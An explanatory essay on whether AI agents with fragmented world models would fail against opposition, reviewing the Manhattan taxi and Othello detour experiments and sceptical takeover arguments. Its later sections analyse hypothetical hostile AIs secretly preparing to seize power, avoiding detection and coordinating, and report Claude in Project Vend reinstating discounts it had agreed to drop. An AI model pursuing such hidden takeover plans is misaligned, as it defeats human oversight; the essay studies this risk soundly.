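# Would opposition break AI agents that have fragmented world models?

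## The question, and the terms it needs

An AI agent is a program that works toward a goal by taking actions and reacting to the results. It may book a trip, repair software, play a game or steer a simulated taxi. Developers mostly test agents where nothing works against them: the rules of the task stay fixed, and any people involved want the agent to finish. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) found that models of Manhattan taxi rides could give nearly perfect directions along the routes they would choose themselves, but went badly wrong once something pushed them off those routes. They attributed this to an incoherent internal map. If they are right, and if other agents resemble those models, then an agent's success without resistance may reveal little about how it would do against it. An agent might fail when it meets a guard,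 a suspicious bank clerk or a new regulation, much as the taxi models failed when they were forced off their routes.

People use this reasoning to judge whether an AI agent could succeed in acting against human wishes. *The bullseye framework*, an essay that argues against AI doom, predicts that training will remove only the flaws that hurt an AI at the work it is trained for. An artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system able to do most of the intellectual work that people do) would then be especially flawed at things nobody built it for, such as conquering the planet. The essay concedes, though, that developers may well train such a system in strategic planning and in getting people to do what it wants. The New Atlantis' *AI Can't Beat Stupid* adds that plans that look smart on paper tend to fail on contact with other people, and cites Vladimir Putin's largely solitary planning of the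 invasion of Ukraine as an example. *The Case for Low-Competence ASI Failure Scenarios* argues instead that a moderately superhuman AI could defeat humanity because humanity would respond so badly.

### World models, whole and fragmented

Two drivers take passengers from the station to the hospital. One has memorised a few hundred routes, turn by turn, while the other knows the map. On an ordinary day, a passenger can't tell them apart. If the police close a bridge, the driver who knows the map works out another way across the river, but the other driver has to hope that the diversion leads onto part of a memorised route.

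The second driver has a world model, an internal representation of the states the environment can be in and how actions change them. Quanta Magazine's *‘World Models,’ an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback* compares it to a snow globe that an AI system carries inside itself and can use to test a decision before acting on it. Researchers use the term in different ways. In what *Beyond World Models* (2025) calls the prevailing conception, world models are internal representations that track objects, their states and the rules by which those states change. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) puts more weight on action. An agent seldom sees the full state of its surroundings, so it needs a running estimate of that state, a way to update the estimate, and a prediction of what would change if it intervened. At the closed bridge, the prediction matters most because the driver needs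 to know where each remaining turn leads.

Engineers sometimes build a world model into an agent as a separate component for planning. Language models, which learn by predicting the next piece of a text or sequence, usually have no such component. An implicit world model is one that nobody built in and that researchers infer from a system's outputs or internal activity.

The two ways of inferring it come with different definitions. Vafa and colleagues work from outputs. They consider worlds with a finite number of states and fixed rules for moving between them, and they count a model as having recovered such a world when

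$$L^{m}(s) = L^{W}(q) \quad \text{for every state } q \text{ and every history } s \text{ that leads to } q.$$

Here $L^{W}(q)$ is the set of legal continuations from state $q$ in the world $W$, and $L^{m}(s)$ is the set of continuations to which the model $m$ gives more than negligible probability after the history $s$. A taxi driver who knows the map has the same onward options at a corner whichever way the taxi arrived, while a driver who relies on memorised routes has options that depend on the route taken there.

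In *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) look inside the network instead. They require a simple function, typically linear, that turns the network's internal activity into a simplified state of the world, such as a robot vacuum cleaner's position on a floor plan. They argue that accurate prediction is not enough, because a program could predict every board in tic-tac-toe from a lookup table, and it would be unhelpful to say that the table models the game. Their definition covers only the current state, and they leave the effects of actions to later work, so a network could meet it and still lack the knowledge needed for a detour.

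A fragmented world model is an implicit world model with parts that are missing or that contradict one another. Some writers call it incoherent or patchy. It may work very well on familiar tasks, and Vafa and colleagues use a variant of the game Connect-4 to show that a high score can be weak evidence of a coherent world model. Players drop disks into seven columns until the whole grid is full, and a move is legal as long as the column has room. If the columns are 1,000 disks high, a program that picks a column at random and keeps no record of the board still makes a legal move on more than 99% of boards, because it can make an illegal move only when a column is full.

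### The argument

A detour is any event that forces an agent off the course it would have chosen and makes it continue from there. Opposition means people, institutions or other agents that act to stop an agent from reaching its goal and can change what they do in response to the agent.

1. Some AI agents have fragmented world models.
2. Agents with fragmented world models fail when something forces them off familiar paths.
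3. Opposition forces agents off familiar paths.
4. So these agents would fail against opposition, even where they succeed without it.

Evidence that some agents have fragmented world models comes from the two methods just described, testing outputs and inspecting internal activity. The evidence has to come from the domain in question, because a model with a sound picture of a board game may still have a patchy picture of an office.

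The natural way to test the claim that such agents fail off familiar paths is to compare the same agent on the same task with and without a detour. *AgentPerturb* (2026) uses this design for agents built on language models. It pairs each undisturbed task with disturbed versions that differ from it in a single respect and scores them all with the same grader, so any difference in score within a pair comes from the disturbance. This comparison can show that an agent does worse, but not why, and *World Modeling in Transformers* (Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas, 2026) disputes that the taxi model's map is broken at all.

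Whether opposition pushes an agent into unfamiliar situations depends on its training as well as its opponents. A locked door is out of distribution (unlike the situations the system met in training) for an agent that has only ever found doors open, but not for one that practised on locks. Game-playing programs often train against opponents from the start, so some resistance is familiar to them. Such training was not standard elsewhere, at least when *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of small test environments for learning agents, came out. Most reinforcement-learning algorithms, which learn by trial and reward, then assumed an environment that does not interfere with the agent's goals.

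The conclusion requires the most direct evidence, which comes from contests in which an agent pursues a goal while somebody resists. It also doesn't follow from the premises as they stand, because an agent can make a mistake and still reach its goal. The driver with the memorised routes may take a wrong turn at the closed bridge, ask a passer-by, and reach the hospital ten minutes late. For the conclusion to follow, "fail" in the second premise must mean that the agent does not recover, or recovers too late or too rarely to reach its goal. The argument covers only agents with fragmented models, so it does not imply that an agent with a perfect map would win.

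### Defenders, institutions and changing conditions

The word "detour" conflates a defender who adapts to the agent, an institution that refuses or delays, and conditions that change without anyone intending it.

Changing conditions, such as a renamed website field, a bankrupt supplier or a server timeout, are the mildest case. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) proposes measures of how well agents handle such disturbances. An agent attempts a set of tasks under normal conditions, then again with tool failures, altered data formats or reworded instructions. Its score is the second success rate divided by the first, capped at one, so an agent that solves 80 tasks under normal conditions and 60 under disturbed ones scores 0.75. The paper intentionally excludes deliberate attacks. A high score therefore supports confidence that an agent can cope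 with mishaps, but it doesn't predict how the agent would fare against an enemy.

Computer security has long distinguished random errors from deliberate attacks. A reliable program has to work despite random errors, which Schneier (2001), in *Foreword to Security Engineering by Ross Anderson*, calls programming Murphy's computer, after the law that whatever can go wrong will. A secure program has to work while an intelligent adversary keeps trying new ways to make it fail. Anderson and Needham named this task "programming Satan's computer" in *Programming Satan's Computer*, which describes an attack on one of Britain's largest banks. The bank stored each customer's encrypted PIN on the card so that cash machines could check it while the central computers were busy overnight, but nothing tied the PIN to the account number. A criminal with a card-encoding machine replaced the account number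 on his own card with someone else's, typed his own PIN and took the other customer's money. Scratches and magnets could have damaged cards for decades without producing that combination, but the criminal found it by looking for a weakness, and then taught others.

In the argument about AI, the agent takes the place of the cash machine, and its opponents look for weaknesses. *AI Safety Gridworlds* includes a simple example. An agent has to open one of two boxes, and only one holds a reward. In one room, a friend guesses the agent's next choice from its past choices and puts the reward there. In another, a foe makes the same guess and puts the reward in the box the agent is least likely to open. An agent that always opens the left box does perfectly with the friend but gets nothing once the foe has learned the habit. It understands the boxes equally well in both rooms, so an agent can lose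 to an opponent just by being predictable, even if its world model has no gaps.

Institutions fall between passive obstacles and active opponents. A compliance office that blocks a transfer, or a permit office that takes six weeks, is a deliberate obstacle, but its rules predate the agent, apply to every applicant, and don't change while the agent looks for a way round them. Institutions do respond eventually. Anderson and Needham's bank began checking every withdrawal online after at least two criminal trials and a good deal of bad publicity. An institution that can revise its rules in response to an agent counts as opposition in the full sense, though it acts slowly. Weather and renamed data fields never respond to the agent, so results about them can support the claim that agents fail in unfamiliar situations, but they can't show how hard real opponents would push agents into those situations.

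### Average case and worst case

Only a defender who adapts searches for the agent's weak points, and the search changes which number matters. Suppose that $S(d)$ is the agent's rate of success when detour $d$ occurs, and $P(d)$ is how often that detour turns up in the ordinary run of things. Then

$$\text{average-case performance} = \sum_{d} P(d)\,S(d), \qquad \text{worst-case performance} = \min_{d} S(d).$$

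A random detour is chosen without regard to the agent's weaknesses, so it tests the agent's average performance. An adversarial detour is chosen because the agent is likely to handle it badly, and a long enough series of well-chosen ones approaches the agent's minimum performance. The average and the minimum can be very different. Suppose a driver goes wrong at one junction in every thousand and passes ten junctions on each trip. If the junctions come up at random, about 1% of trips go wrong ($1 - 0.999^{10} \approx 0.01$). A rival who knows where the bad junction is, and can close enough streets to send every trip through it, can make every trip go wrong.

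Whether improving an AI agent's average performance also improves its worst-case performance is an empirical question. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes it as a key one, because if it does, ordinary progress in AI would also make agents robust. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) still described good worst-case performance as an unsolved problem, while average performance was improving fast.

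Most real defenders do better than chance but worse than the perfect search. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026) recommends measuring this middle ground with conditional value at risk, which is the agent's average result against the most damaging fraction $\alpha$ of attackers. At $\alpha = 1$ it averages over all attackers, at $\alpha = 0.05$ it covers the most damaging twentieth, and as $\alpha$ shrinks it approaches the result against the single worst attacker. The same paper stresses that researchers have to tune an attacker afresh against each defended agent, which suggests that a search can take a lot of effort. A night guard who hears a noise and changes his round is adapting, but he may never learn which of the intruder's habits to exploit. In that case, the intruder's average result is a better guide to the night's outcome than the worst result.

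## The Manhattan taxi experiment and what detours did to it

The experiment that started the argument tested the same models on random and adversarial detours, so it also gives a first measure of how much more harm adversarial detours do. Vafa and colleagues chose taxi directions because anyone can check a proposed turn against a street map of Manhattan. A model that has learned the streets from lists of turns should behave as if it had that map.

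### Routes as sequences

The researchers began with records of New York taxi rides from January to March 2014. The records give the start and end of each ride but not the route between them, so the researchers generated routes themselves. Their version of Manhattan has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets, each of which leads from one intersection to the next. At a typical intersection, a taxi has two legal ways to continue.

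Each route becomes a sequence of tokens, the units that a language model reads and writes. The origin and destination come first, then one compass direction per move, such as N or SW, then a marker that ends the trip. Vafa and colleagues trained transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models, to predict the next token in three collections of routes:

- **Shortest paths.** For each ride in the records, the shortest route between its two ends (2.9 million routes, 120 million tokens).
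- **Noisy shortest paths.** The same idea, but with street lengths altered at random to imitate traffic, in 50 different versions (31 million routes, 1.7 billion tokens).
- **Random walks.** A random starting point followed by between 3 and 100 random legal moves, with the last intersection serving as the destination (91 million routes, 4.7 billion tokens).

All three models use the design of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, but they were trained from scratch, without ordinary text. The shortest-path model has 89 million parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network, and the other two have 1.5 billion each. The models also differ in the amount of training data and the kind of route they learned from.

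The models gave valid directions for 96% to 99% of trips between pairs of origins and destinations that were not in their training data. The shortest-path model found the true shortest route 97% of the time.

### Why a legal next move proves little

To test whether the models had learned the map, Vafa and colleagues treated the city as a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed list of states and a rule that maps each state and symbol to either the next state or a rejection. Each state here pairs the current intersection with the destination, and the symbols are the compass directions and an end marker. The rule rejects a direction with no street and an end marker anywhere but at the destination. There are about 21 million acceptable states ($4{,}580^2$ pairs, plus one for a finished trip).

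The Myhill-Nerode theorem, a result from the late 1950s, implies that in the smallest automaton that accepts a given set of sequences, any two states differ in at least one continuation, which is legal from one and illegal from the other. An examiner can therefore tell two states apart by checking what may follow them, without looking inside the automaton. The continuation that separates them may be long, however, which makes it harder to find.

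The variant of Connect-4 in which players fill the whole grid shows why this matters. Suppose that two boards differ only in column 3, which has room for two more disks on board A and five on board B, and that the other columns have plenty of room. For the next two moves, every column is legal on both boards. The legal moves first differ when a player tries to drop a third disk into column 3, which is allowed on B but not on A. For one pair of boards that Vafa and colleagues draw, the shortest sequence that distinguishes them takes four moves, while others distinguish them only at the thirtieth move.

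The researchers prove that a model whose next moves are perfect in every state has recovered the whole automaton. A nearly perfect model may not have, because its few errors can fall on exactly the moves that distinguish two states.

### Compression and distinction

The two tests that Vafa and colleagues propose look at those places directly. Let the boundary $B^{W}(q_1,q_2)$ be the set of continuations that are legal from state $q_1$ and become illegal from state $q_2$ only at their last move. In the example, three disks in a row into column 3 belong to the boundary between B and A. The model has a boundary of its own, $B^{m}(s_1,s_2)$, which contains the continuations that it accepts after the history $s_1$ but rejects, again only at the last move, after the history $s_2$. "Accepts" here means that the model gives every move a probability above 1%. With $L^W$ and $L^m$ standing, as before,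 for the continuations that the world allows and the model accepts, two fractions compare the boundaries:

$$\text{recall} = \frac{|B^{W}(q_1,q_2) \cap (L^{m}(s_1)\setminus L^{m}(s_2))|}{|B^{W}(q_1,q_2)|}, \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{|B^{m}(s_1,s_2) \cap (L^{W}(q_1)\setminus L^{W}(q_2))|}{|B^{m}(s_1,s_2)|}.$$

Recall is the share of real differences between two states that the model reproduces. Precision is the share of differences in the model's output that are real. The Connect-4 program that picks columns at random accepts every move in every position, so its recall is zero no matter how good its next moves look.

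The *distinction* test applies both fractions to pairs of different states. The *compression* test takes two histories that lead to the same state, such as two taxis bound for the same hospital that reach the same corner by different streets. The same continuations are legal for both taxis, so the model makes a mistake if it treats them differently. The researchers sampled 30 continuations after one history and checked them after the other, and the pair failed if the model rejected even one move. The table compares the results with those of two older tests. The next-move test measures how often the move the model ranks as most likely is legal. The location probe is a simple classifier that tries to identify the taxi's current intersection from the network's internal activity.

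| Model | Next-move test | Location probe | Compression precision | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Noisy shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| True map | 1.00 | – | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

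All three trained models look excellent on the older tests. The two shortest-path models do badly on all the new ones. The random-walk model tells different states apart almost perfectly, but it treats identical states as different half the time. Its compression score is 100% when the test checks only the next move, but 50% when it checks whole continuations.

The exact scores depend on the choice of a 1% threshold. The random-walk model's compression score is 0.16 if a move needs a probability of 10% to count as accepted and 0.99 if it needs only one in a million, but its distinction recall falls to 0.11 at the lower threshold. No threshold the researchers tried gave any model good scores on every measure.

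The distinction scores of the shortest-path models have a more basic problem. A model trained on shortest paths should give almost no probability to a legal but wasteful turn, and the test counts this as a gap in its map. A cab driver who knows every street would also refuse to drive north to reach a hospital in the south. The low scores therefore reflect both ignorance of the streets and a learned preference for short routes. This affects the compression test less, because both taxis are at the same corner with the same destination, so the model should prefer the same routes for each.

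### The reconstructed map

Vafa and colleagues also drew the city that the models' directions imply. They asked each model for 6,400 routes and fed them to an algorithm that starts with the real intersections and no streets. It adds real streets where a route is legal. When a route takes a turn that doesn't exist, it adds a made-up street to a nearby intersection, choosing the street that makes as many of the route's following moves legal as possible. The algorithm allows only one street per compass direction at each intersection, caps the number and length of streets, and abandons routes it can't fit.

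The map drawn from the random-walk model's routes has streets that run in physically impossible directions, such as one labelled northwest that heads east, and others that would need flyovers across the neighbourhood. To test whether random errors could produce such a map, the researchers took correct routes and changed directions at random, at the model's own error rate. The map drawn from these routes was much closer to the real Manhattan.

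For these drawings, the researchers picked origins and destinations evenly from across the city. This is harder than the usual test, and it lowered the share of valid routes from over 95% to between 65% and 80%. A second set of drawings, based on 50,000 routes per model between pairs like those in training, looked similar. The control shows that the errors are systematic, but it doesn't show that the network contains a map like the ones drawn. Beckmann and colleagues later found a highly faithful map inside the random-walk model.

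### The detour test

The detour test asks for less than the boundary tests. The model doesn't have to rate every legal continuation as likely. It only has to keep choosing legal turns and arrive. The procedure runs as follows:

1. The researchers give the model an origin and a destination.
2. The model proposes the turn to which it gives the highest probability.
3. With probability $p$, the researchers discard the proposal. For a random detour, they substitute a legal turn picked by chance. For an adversarial detour, they substitute the legal turn that the model ranks lowest. They make sure that a route of fewer than 100 moves to the destination still exists.
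4. The turn that was actually taken joins the history, and the model proposes the next one.
5. The trip counts as valid if all its turns are legal and it ends at the destination.

The table gives the share of valid trips.

| Detours | Model | $p=0$ | 1% | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Shortest paths | 0.99 | 0.69 | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Random | Noisy shortest paths | 0.96 | 0.52 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
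| Random | Random walks | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.74 |
| Adversarial | Shortest paths | 0.99 | 0.66 | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Adversarial | Noisy shortest paths | 0.96 | 0.64 | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Adversarial | Random walks | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.51 |

A program with the true map scores 1.00 in every column.

The fall from 0.99 to 0.69 understates the effect of detours, because most trips at $p = 1\%$ contain none. Routes in the shortest-path collection average about 38 moves, and the chance that a trip of that length has at least one detour is $1 - 0.99^{38} \approx 0.32$. The share of failed trips was 0.31. These figures are consistent with a model that fails on nearly every trip with at least one detour.

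The standard errors in the middle of the range are about 0.05, which suggests roughly a hundred trips per cell, so chance could have affected the results. In *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) trained a new model on the shortest-path data, ran 1,000 trips with random detours at 1%, and got 0.692.

Adversarial detours did hardly more damage to the two shortest-path models than random ones. The difference between valid-trip shares of 0.69 and 0.66 is well within the margin of error, and the noisy model did better against the adversary when 1% of moves were overridden. This makes sense if almost any detour makes a trip fail, since an adversary then gains little by choosing which detour to impose. The choice of detour mattered only for the random-walk model, and only when the researchers overrode three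 moves in four. In that case, the share of valid trips was 0.74 with random detours and 0.51 with adversarial ones.

That last condition is very harsh. According to Beckmann and colleagues, the adversarial test stops forcing detours once the model has just enough moves left to reach the destination. A model that learned from aimless wandering may then have to drive straight to a distant goal with no moves to spare. Some of its failures may come from that move limit rather than from errors in its map of the streets.

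The adversary is weak, though. It looks only one move ahead and picks moves the model considers unlikely, without checking whether the model does badly afterwards. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) later introduced stronger adversaries for chess. The taxi results therefore don't establish the worst case for the random-walk model, which might be well below 0.51.

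### One percent of moves, not of streets

At $p = 1\%$, the researchers override about one move in a hundred, and the street the model would have taken stays open for the rest of the trip. No street closes, though press accounts often describe the experiment as closing 1% of Manhattan's streets. That description goes back to Vafa, who said in MIT's *Despite its impressive output, generative AI doesn’t have a coherent understanding* (2024) that accuracy drops from nearly 100% to 67% "if we close just 1 percent of the possible streets".

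The figure of 0.67 for the shortest-path model with random detours comes from the first version of *Evaluating the World Model Implicit* (2024). The final version has 0.69, a trivial change. However, the corresponding figure for the noisy shortest-path model fell from 0.74 to 0.52 between the versions, which is a reason not to rely on any single figure in the middle of the range.

Closing streets and overriding a driver's moves test different abilities. Closing 1% of the streets would remove about 98 of them and change the map. Even a driver who knew the old map perfectly would turn into a closed street unless somebody told him about it, and he would have to remember the closure afterwards. When the researchers override a move, the old map remains correct, and the driver only has to work out where he is and continue from there. A defender who locks a door or revokes a password creates a lasting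 obstacle, like a closed street. The experiment didn't test lasting obstacles, so its results don't show how they would affect a model. They may be harder to handle than overridden moves, or easier if the model gets a clear error message.

Detours caused the models trained on shortest paths to fail, but the random-walk model completed every trip in the sample with one move in ten overridden. MIT's account also reports that detours caused all the navigation models to fail, which is inaccurate.

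### Why random walks helped

Vafa explains the difference using the board game Othello. Championship players avoid bad moves, so a model trained on their games rarely sees what follows one, whereas a model trained on games between two computers playing at random would eventually see everything. Similarly, a shortest taxi route never doubles back or overshoots, so a model trained on such routes has almost no examples of a taxi that has just gone the wrong way. Random walks consist largely of such moves, so the model trained on them was used to detours.

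The comparison isn't clean, since the random-walk model is about 17 times as large as the shortest-path model and had about 39 times as much data. The noisy shortest-path model is as large as the random-walk model and processed more tokens in total (about 8.4 billion against 4.7 billion), because it went through its data five times and the random-walk model only once. It was still as fragile as the small model, so size and amount of training alone evidently didn't produce the robustness.

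*Cognitive Maps in Language Models* (Baumgartner, Burgess and colleagues, 2025) compared the two kinds of training more directly. It trained copies of the same small GPT-2 network on a million randomised 4×4 grids. One copy learned to predict the next step of random walks. Another was given a walk that visits every square once and then had to produce the shortest path between two squares. The random-walk copy predicted legal next steps with 98.3% accuracy on 5×5 grids, which it had not been trained on. The shortest-path copy was perfect on its own task, but on the larger grid it found only 3.6% of the paths from one edge to the opposite one. Finding a path is harder than finding a legal step, so the gap between the scores overstates the gap in knowledge.

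The same researchers also erased the stored record of past directions at successive layers to see how the networks worked. The random-walk copy no longer needed that record from the eighth of its twelve layers onward, because it had already turned the moves into a position. The shortest-path copy depended on the list of moves at every layer. Further training with random walks as context made it much better on larger grids, but it still depended on the list. This suggests that an agent that first learns to follow good routes may later gain some flexibility without acquiring a map.

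Changes to the training method have helped less than changes to the data, at least on shortest paths. Zhong and colleagues had their models predict up to eight tokens ahead and tied those predictions to the network's later internal states, which raised the share of valid trips with 1% detours from 69.2% to 73.3%. Training changes helped more with random walks. Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, found that one pass through the random-walk data wasn't enough for training to settle, so they made six. Their standard model then completed 85% of trips with 75% random detours. Two other training methods, one of which has the network predict its own next internal state, reached 95%. Vafa and colleagues' model thus scored only 74% in the same condition partly because it hadn't finished learning.

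In the taxi experiment, the training routes determined how well a transformer handled detours. With the same architecture and the same city, one set of routes produced a model that usually failed after a single wrong turn, while another produced a model that could handle dozens. The weakness is therefore not fixed in transformers, and in judging whether opposition would break an agent, what it has practised matters at least as much as how well it performs undisturbed.

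### Othello and seating puzzles

Vafa and colleagues repeated the experiment on two transformers that other researchers had trained to continue Othello games, one on championship games and the other on synthetic ones. In Othello, players take turns placing disks on an 8×8 board, and the rules allow only some squares at each turn. A game counts as valid if all the model's moves are legal, even if they are bad.

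Without interference, both models produced only valid games, but the championship model's compression score was 0.00 and the synthetic model's was 0.98. When the researchers replaced 1% of the moves with random legal ones, the championship model's share of valid games fell to 0.66, and at 10% it fell to 0.05. With adversarial replacements at the same rates, the shares were 0.70 and 0.01. The synthetic model stayed at 0.96 or higher in every condition, even with half its moves replaced by the ones it ranked lowest. It is the paper's clearest example of a model with both a coherent world model and resistance to detours, and it shows that ordinary next-token training can produce such a model.

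The championship model also shows the limits of training on expert play. Its training games included plenty of opposition, but only from strong players trying hard to win, and legal moves that such players would seldom make were enough to cause errors.

In the last application, eight general-purpose language models from 2024 or earlier, including GPT-4 and Llama 3, had to work out who sits where from statements about three people and three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle in which the statements settled the full arrangement. In the compression test, the researchers gave a model two sets of statements that left the same arrangements open, and asked whether a further statement was consistent with each. GPT-4 treated the two sets alike in only 21% of cases. The best score was 53%, from Qwen 1.5 with 110 billion parameters, and no model scored above 0.57 on distinction recall. These models are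 now several generations old. The puzzles also had no detour condition, so they bear on whether a language model can answer correctly with an inconsistent picture of the problem, but not on how it copes when something interferes.

### The authors' conclusion and its limits

Vafa and colleagues attribute the fragility to incoherent world models, but they write about generative models in general, not agents that face human resistance. They name their reliance on finite automata as the main limitation. Their tests need a complete list of states and exact rules, which exist for a street grid or a board game but not for an office or a criminal investigation. They expect the ideas behind compression and distinction to carry over to richer worlds, but leave that to future work.

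The models were also far simpler than the agents in the argument. Apart from the language models in the seating puzzles, each was a small network that had learned a single task from scratch. The taxi models had no tools, so they couldn't consult a map or look up their position, and had to infer it from the origin and their moves so far. They took the most probable turn each time, without searching through several routes before committing to one.

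The models also had no chance to correct a mistake. A single illegal turn made the whole trip invalid, and the model was never told that the street didn't exist. A driver who tried to turn left and found a wall there would notice and try something else. The scores therefore measure how often a model completes a disturbed trip without an illegal move. Vafa and colleagues ran no version in which the model could learn of its mistake and choose again.

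## The case that resistance would break agents with fragmented world models

The taxi models went wrong even though the city's streets never changed, whereas an AI that tried to seize power would have to plan around billions of people, any of whom might do something it hadn't foreseen. Several writers conclude that its plans would break down, but they don't all blame its world model. Some expect ordinary errors of judgement, and others think any planner's plans would fail in the real world, however good its world model.

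### Plans that depend on human reactions

The pseudonymous essayist titotal, a computational physicist, argues in *The first AGI will be a buggy mess* and several later essays that every person has mental flaws and every complex program has bugs, so AGI will probably have both. More intelligence or evidence won't necessarily remove them. If an AI is practically certain that the Earth is flat, each new photograph from space will only lead it to a more elaborate conspiracy theory.

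According to titotal, an AI deciding how and when to take over the world would have to model the whole world, including human responses that nobody can predict. It would lack the information needed for some steps, just as someone who has only read a person's chat messages lacks the information to guess their password on the first try. Other steps would take too much computation to solve exactly, so the AI would have to approximate and then experiment to see whether the approximation was good enough. Experiments take time and sometimes fail, and people could catch the AI running them, for example while it tests a weapon.

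Another sceptical argument is that an AI would have no good way to practise. Game-playing programs can learn from millions of games, but there is no archive of successful campaigns against humanity, and real experiments would be too slow and costly. A simulation would help only if it predicted how people and institutions respond, and building one would require the world model that the AI lacks. The taxi models trained on shortest paths had a similar problem, because they had almost no examples of what follows a wrong turn. The argument is weaker if an AI can learn the necessary skills separately, in ordinary commercial work.

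According to titotal, the AI that most badly misjudges its chances of success will attack first. One commenter on *The first AGI will be a buggy mess* objected that the first version that works well enough to do anything will also be debugged enough to be a threat, but an AI can be a threat and still misjudge its chances.

### A thousand forecasts and one early attack

In titotal's toy model, 1,000 hostile AIs exist at the same time and prepare in secret. Each needs ten years of preparation to have, say, an 80% chance of winning, but none of them knows this figure. Each AI makes its own estimate $T_i$ and attacks when that time is up. The estimates follow a normal distribution with a mean of 10 years and a standard deviation of 2, so the AIs are right on average. The date of the first attack, however, depends only on the lowest estimate:

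$$P(\text{no attack by year } t) = \left[1 - \Phi\!\left(\frac{t-10}{2}\right)\right]^{1000}.$$

Here $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below $z$. Year 4 is three standard deviations below the mean, so any one AI has a 0.135% chance of having attacked by then. The chance that all 1,000 are still waiting is $0.99865^{1000} \approx 0.26$, so the first attack comes before year 4 in about 74% of cases. In titotal's simulations, the first attack most often comes at about 3.8 years.

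If the attack fails, people take it as a warning and tighten monitoring and regulation, which makes success harder for the AIs that judged the task correctly. In a second version of the model, the AIs appear one after another over five years, while the preparation they need falls from ten years to one and the standard deviation of their estimates falls from three years to one. In 10,000 runs, the median first attack came after 1.7 years, and the median attacker was 7.6 years too early.

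titotal considers several objections:

- **There may be few AIs.** With ten of them, the first attack most often comes at about 7.5 years. With three, there is still only a one-in-eight chance that none attacks early. titotal doubts that the number will be so small, especially if each version of a model counts separately.
- **The AIs may be cautious.** An AI could wait until it was 99.999% sure of winning. But all of them would have to be that patient, and an AI that expects a stronger rival to replace it has a reason to gamble.
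- **They may restrain one another.** A coalition could suppress reckless members, but people might discover it, and its members couldn't be sure that the others would act rationally.
- **One AI may improve extremely fast.** titotal concedes that the argument would then fail, but considers such a jump very unlikely.
- **The task may look too hard to attempt early.** In one run, the AIs appeared over 50 years and the preparation they needed fell from 100 years to one. The early AIs waited so long that later, more accurate ones overtook them. When the starting figure was 70 years, the first attack was premature again.

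The result also depends on the AIs' errors being independent, because the formula multiplies 1,000 probabilities together. AIs that share a base model or training data would tend to make the same mistakes. If each pair of estimates had a correlation of 0.9, the part of the error specific to each AI would have a standard deviation of only about 0.63 years, and the first attack would come at about year 8 on average. With perfect correlation, all 1,000 would attack at the same moment. That moment would be too early half the time, but 1,000 simultaneous attackers might be harder to stop than one.

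The model also doesn't show that an early attack would fail. An early attacker has less than an 80% chance of winning, but how much less depends on how quickly the odds improve with preparation, which the model leaves out. The model represents each AI's knowledge of the world only as a single noisy forecast. It gives a reason to expect that some overconfident AI will attack too soon, but it can't predict whether a particular capable AI would fail if people resisted it.

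### Marcus on models that don't keep up

In *Generative AI’s crippling and widespread failure to induce robust models* (2025), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus defines world models as persistent, stable and updatable internal representations of the things in some part of the world. A wandering ant has one because it keeps a running record of its position, which lets it walk straight home. In his view, language models operate without one. A programmer can point to the part of a chess program that stores the board, but nobody can point to where a language model stores and updates its information about a particular person.

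Marcus's main example is chess. Games often open with well-known sequences of moves, which a language model can imitate without tracking the board. By the middle game there are billions of possible positions, so memorized sequences no longer help, and the models start to make illegal moves. ChatGPT correctly explained to Marcus that a queen can't jump over a knight, but it made that move in a reader's game. The computer scientist Mathieu Acher forced o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2025, into illegal moves after four moves in one game and six in another. Acher's result is more relevant here because he was trying to produce errors, as an opponent would.

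A year later, in July 2026, jonathan published *Frontier LLMs Fail to Maintain an Internal Model*, which includes a summary by Claude of results from the benchmark ChessBench. The best language models still lost track of the board and sometimes made illegal moves.

Marcus also discusses Project Vend, in which Anthropic had Claude run a small shop. An employee asked why the shop gave Anthropic staff a discount when 99% of its customers were Anthropic staff. Claude agreed that this was a good point and said it would eliminate discount codes, but it was offering them again within days. This happened without any enemy opposing Claude, whose customers simply liked bargains. Marcus calls the idea of using such obtuse tools in the fog of war "halfway between alarming and preposterous".

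Marcus infers from these examples of unreliable behaviour that the world model is missing. That inference is disputable, since a system may represent a situation correctly and still act badly. His claim that language models never form proper models of anything is also too strong, because the Othello model trained on synthetic games behaved almost exactly as if it had one. He is also mainly describing language models without tools. He regards web search as a partial workaround for their unreliable memory of facts, and an agent allowed to run a chess program can likewise use that program's record of the board instead of its own.

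### Friction

In the New Atlantis essay that cited Putin's invasion plans, Adam Elkus borrows the idea of friction from the military theorist Carl von Clausewitz, though he doesn't mention world models. Friction is the world's resistance: information turns out to be false, equipment breaks, and people have interests of their own. Elkus complains that in stories of AI takeover, only humans suffer from friction, while the AI gets everyone to do what it wants.

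People already game the automated systems meant to manage them. Uber and Lyft drivers have colluded to trigger surge pricing in the companies' software, and much of the internet's advertising economy depends on fake users and clicks. An AI that relied on such data to understand people would be learning partly from their fraud. Even with enormous resources, public health bodies couldn't get many Americans to wear masks during the Covid-19 pandemic.

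These cases show that friction makes control difficult and incomplete, but not that it defeats the controller. Uber's software, for example, still sets prices. Elkus admits that his objections don't decisively refute the takeover scenarios.

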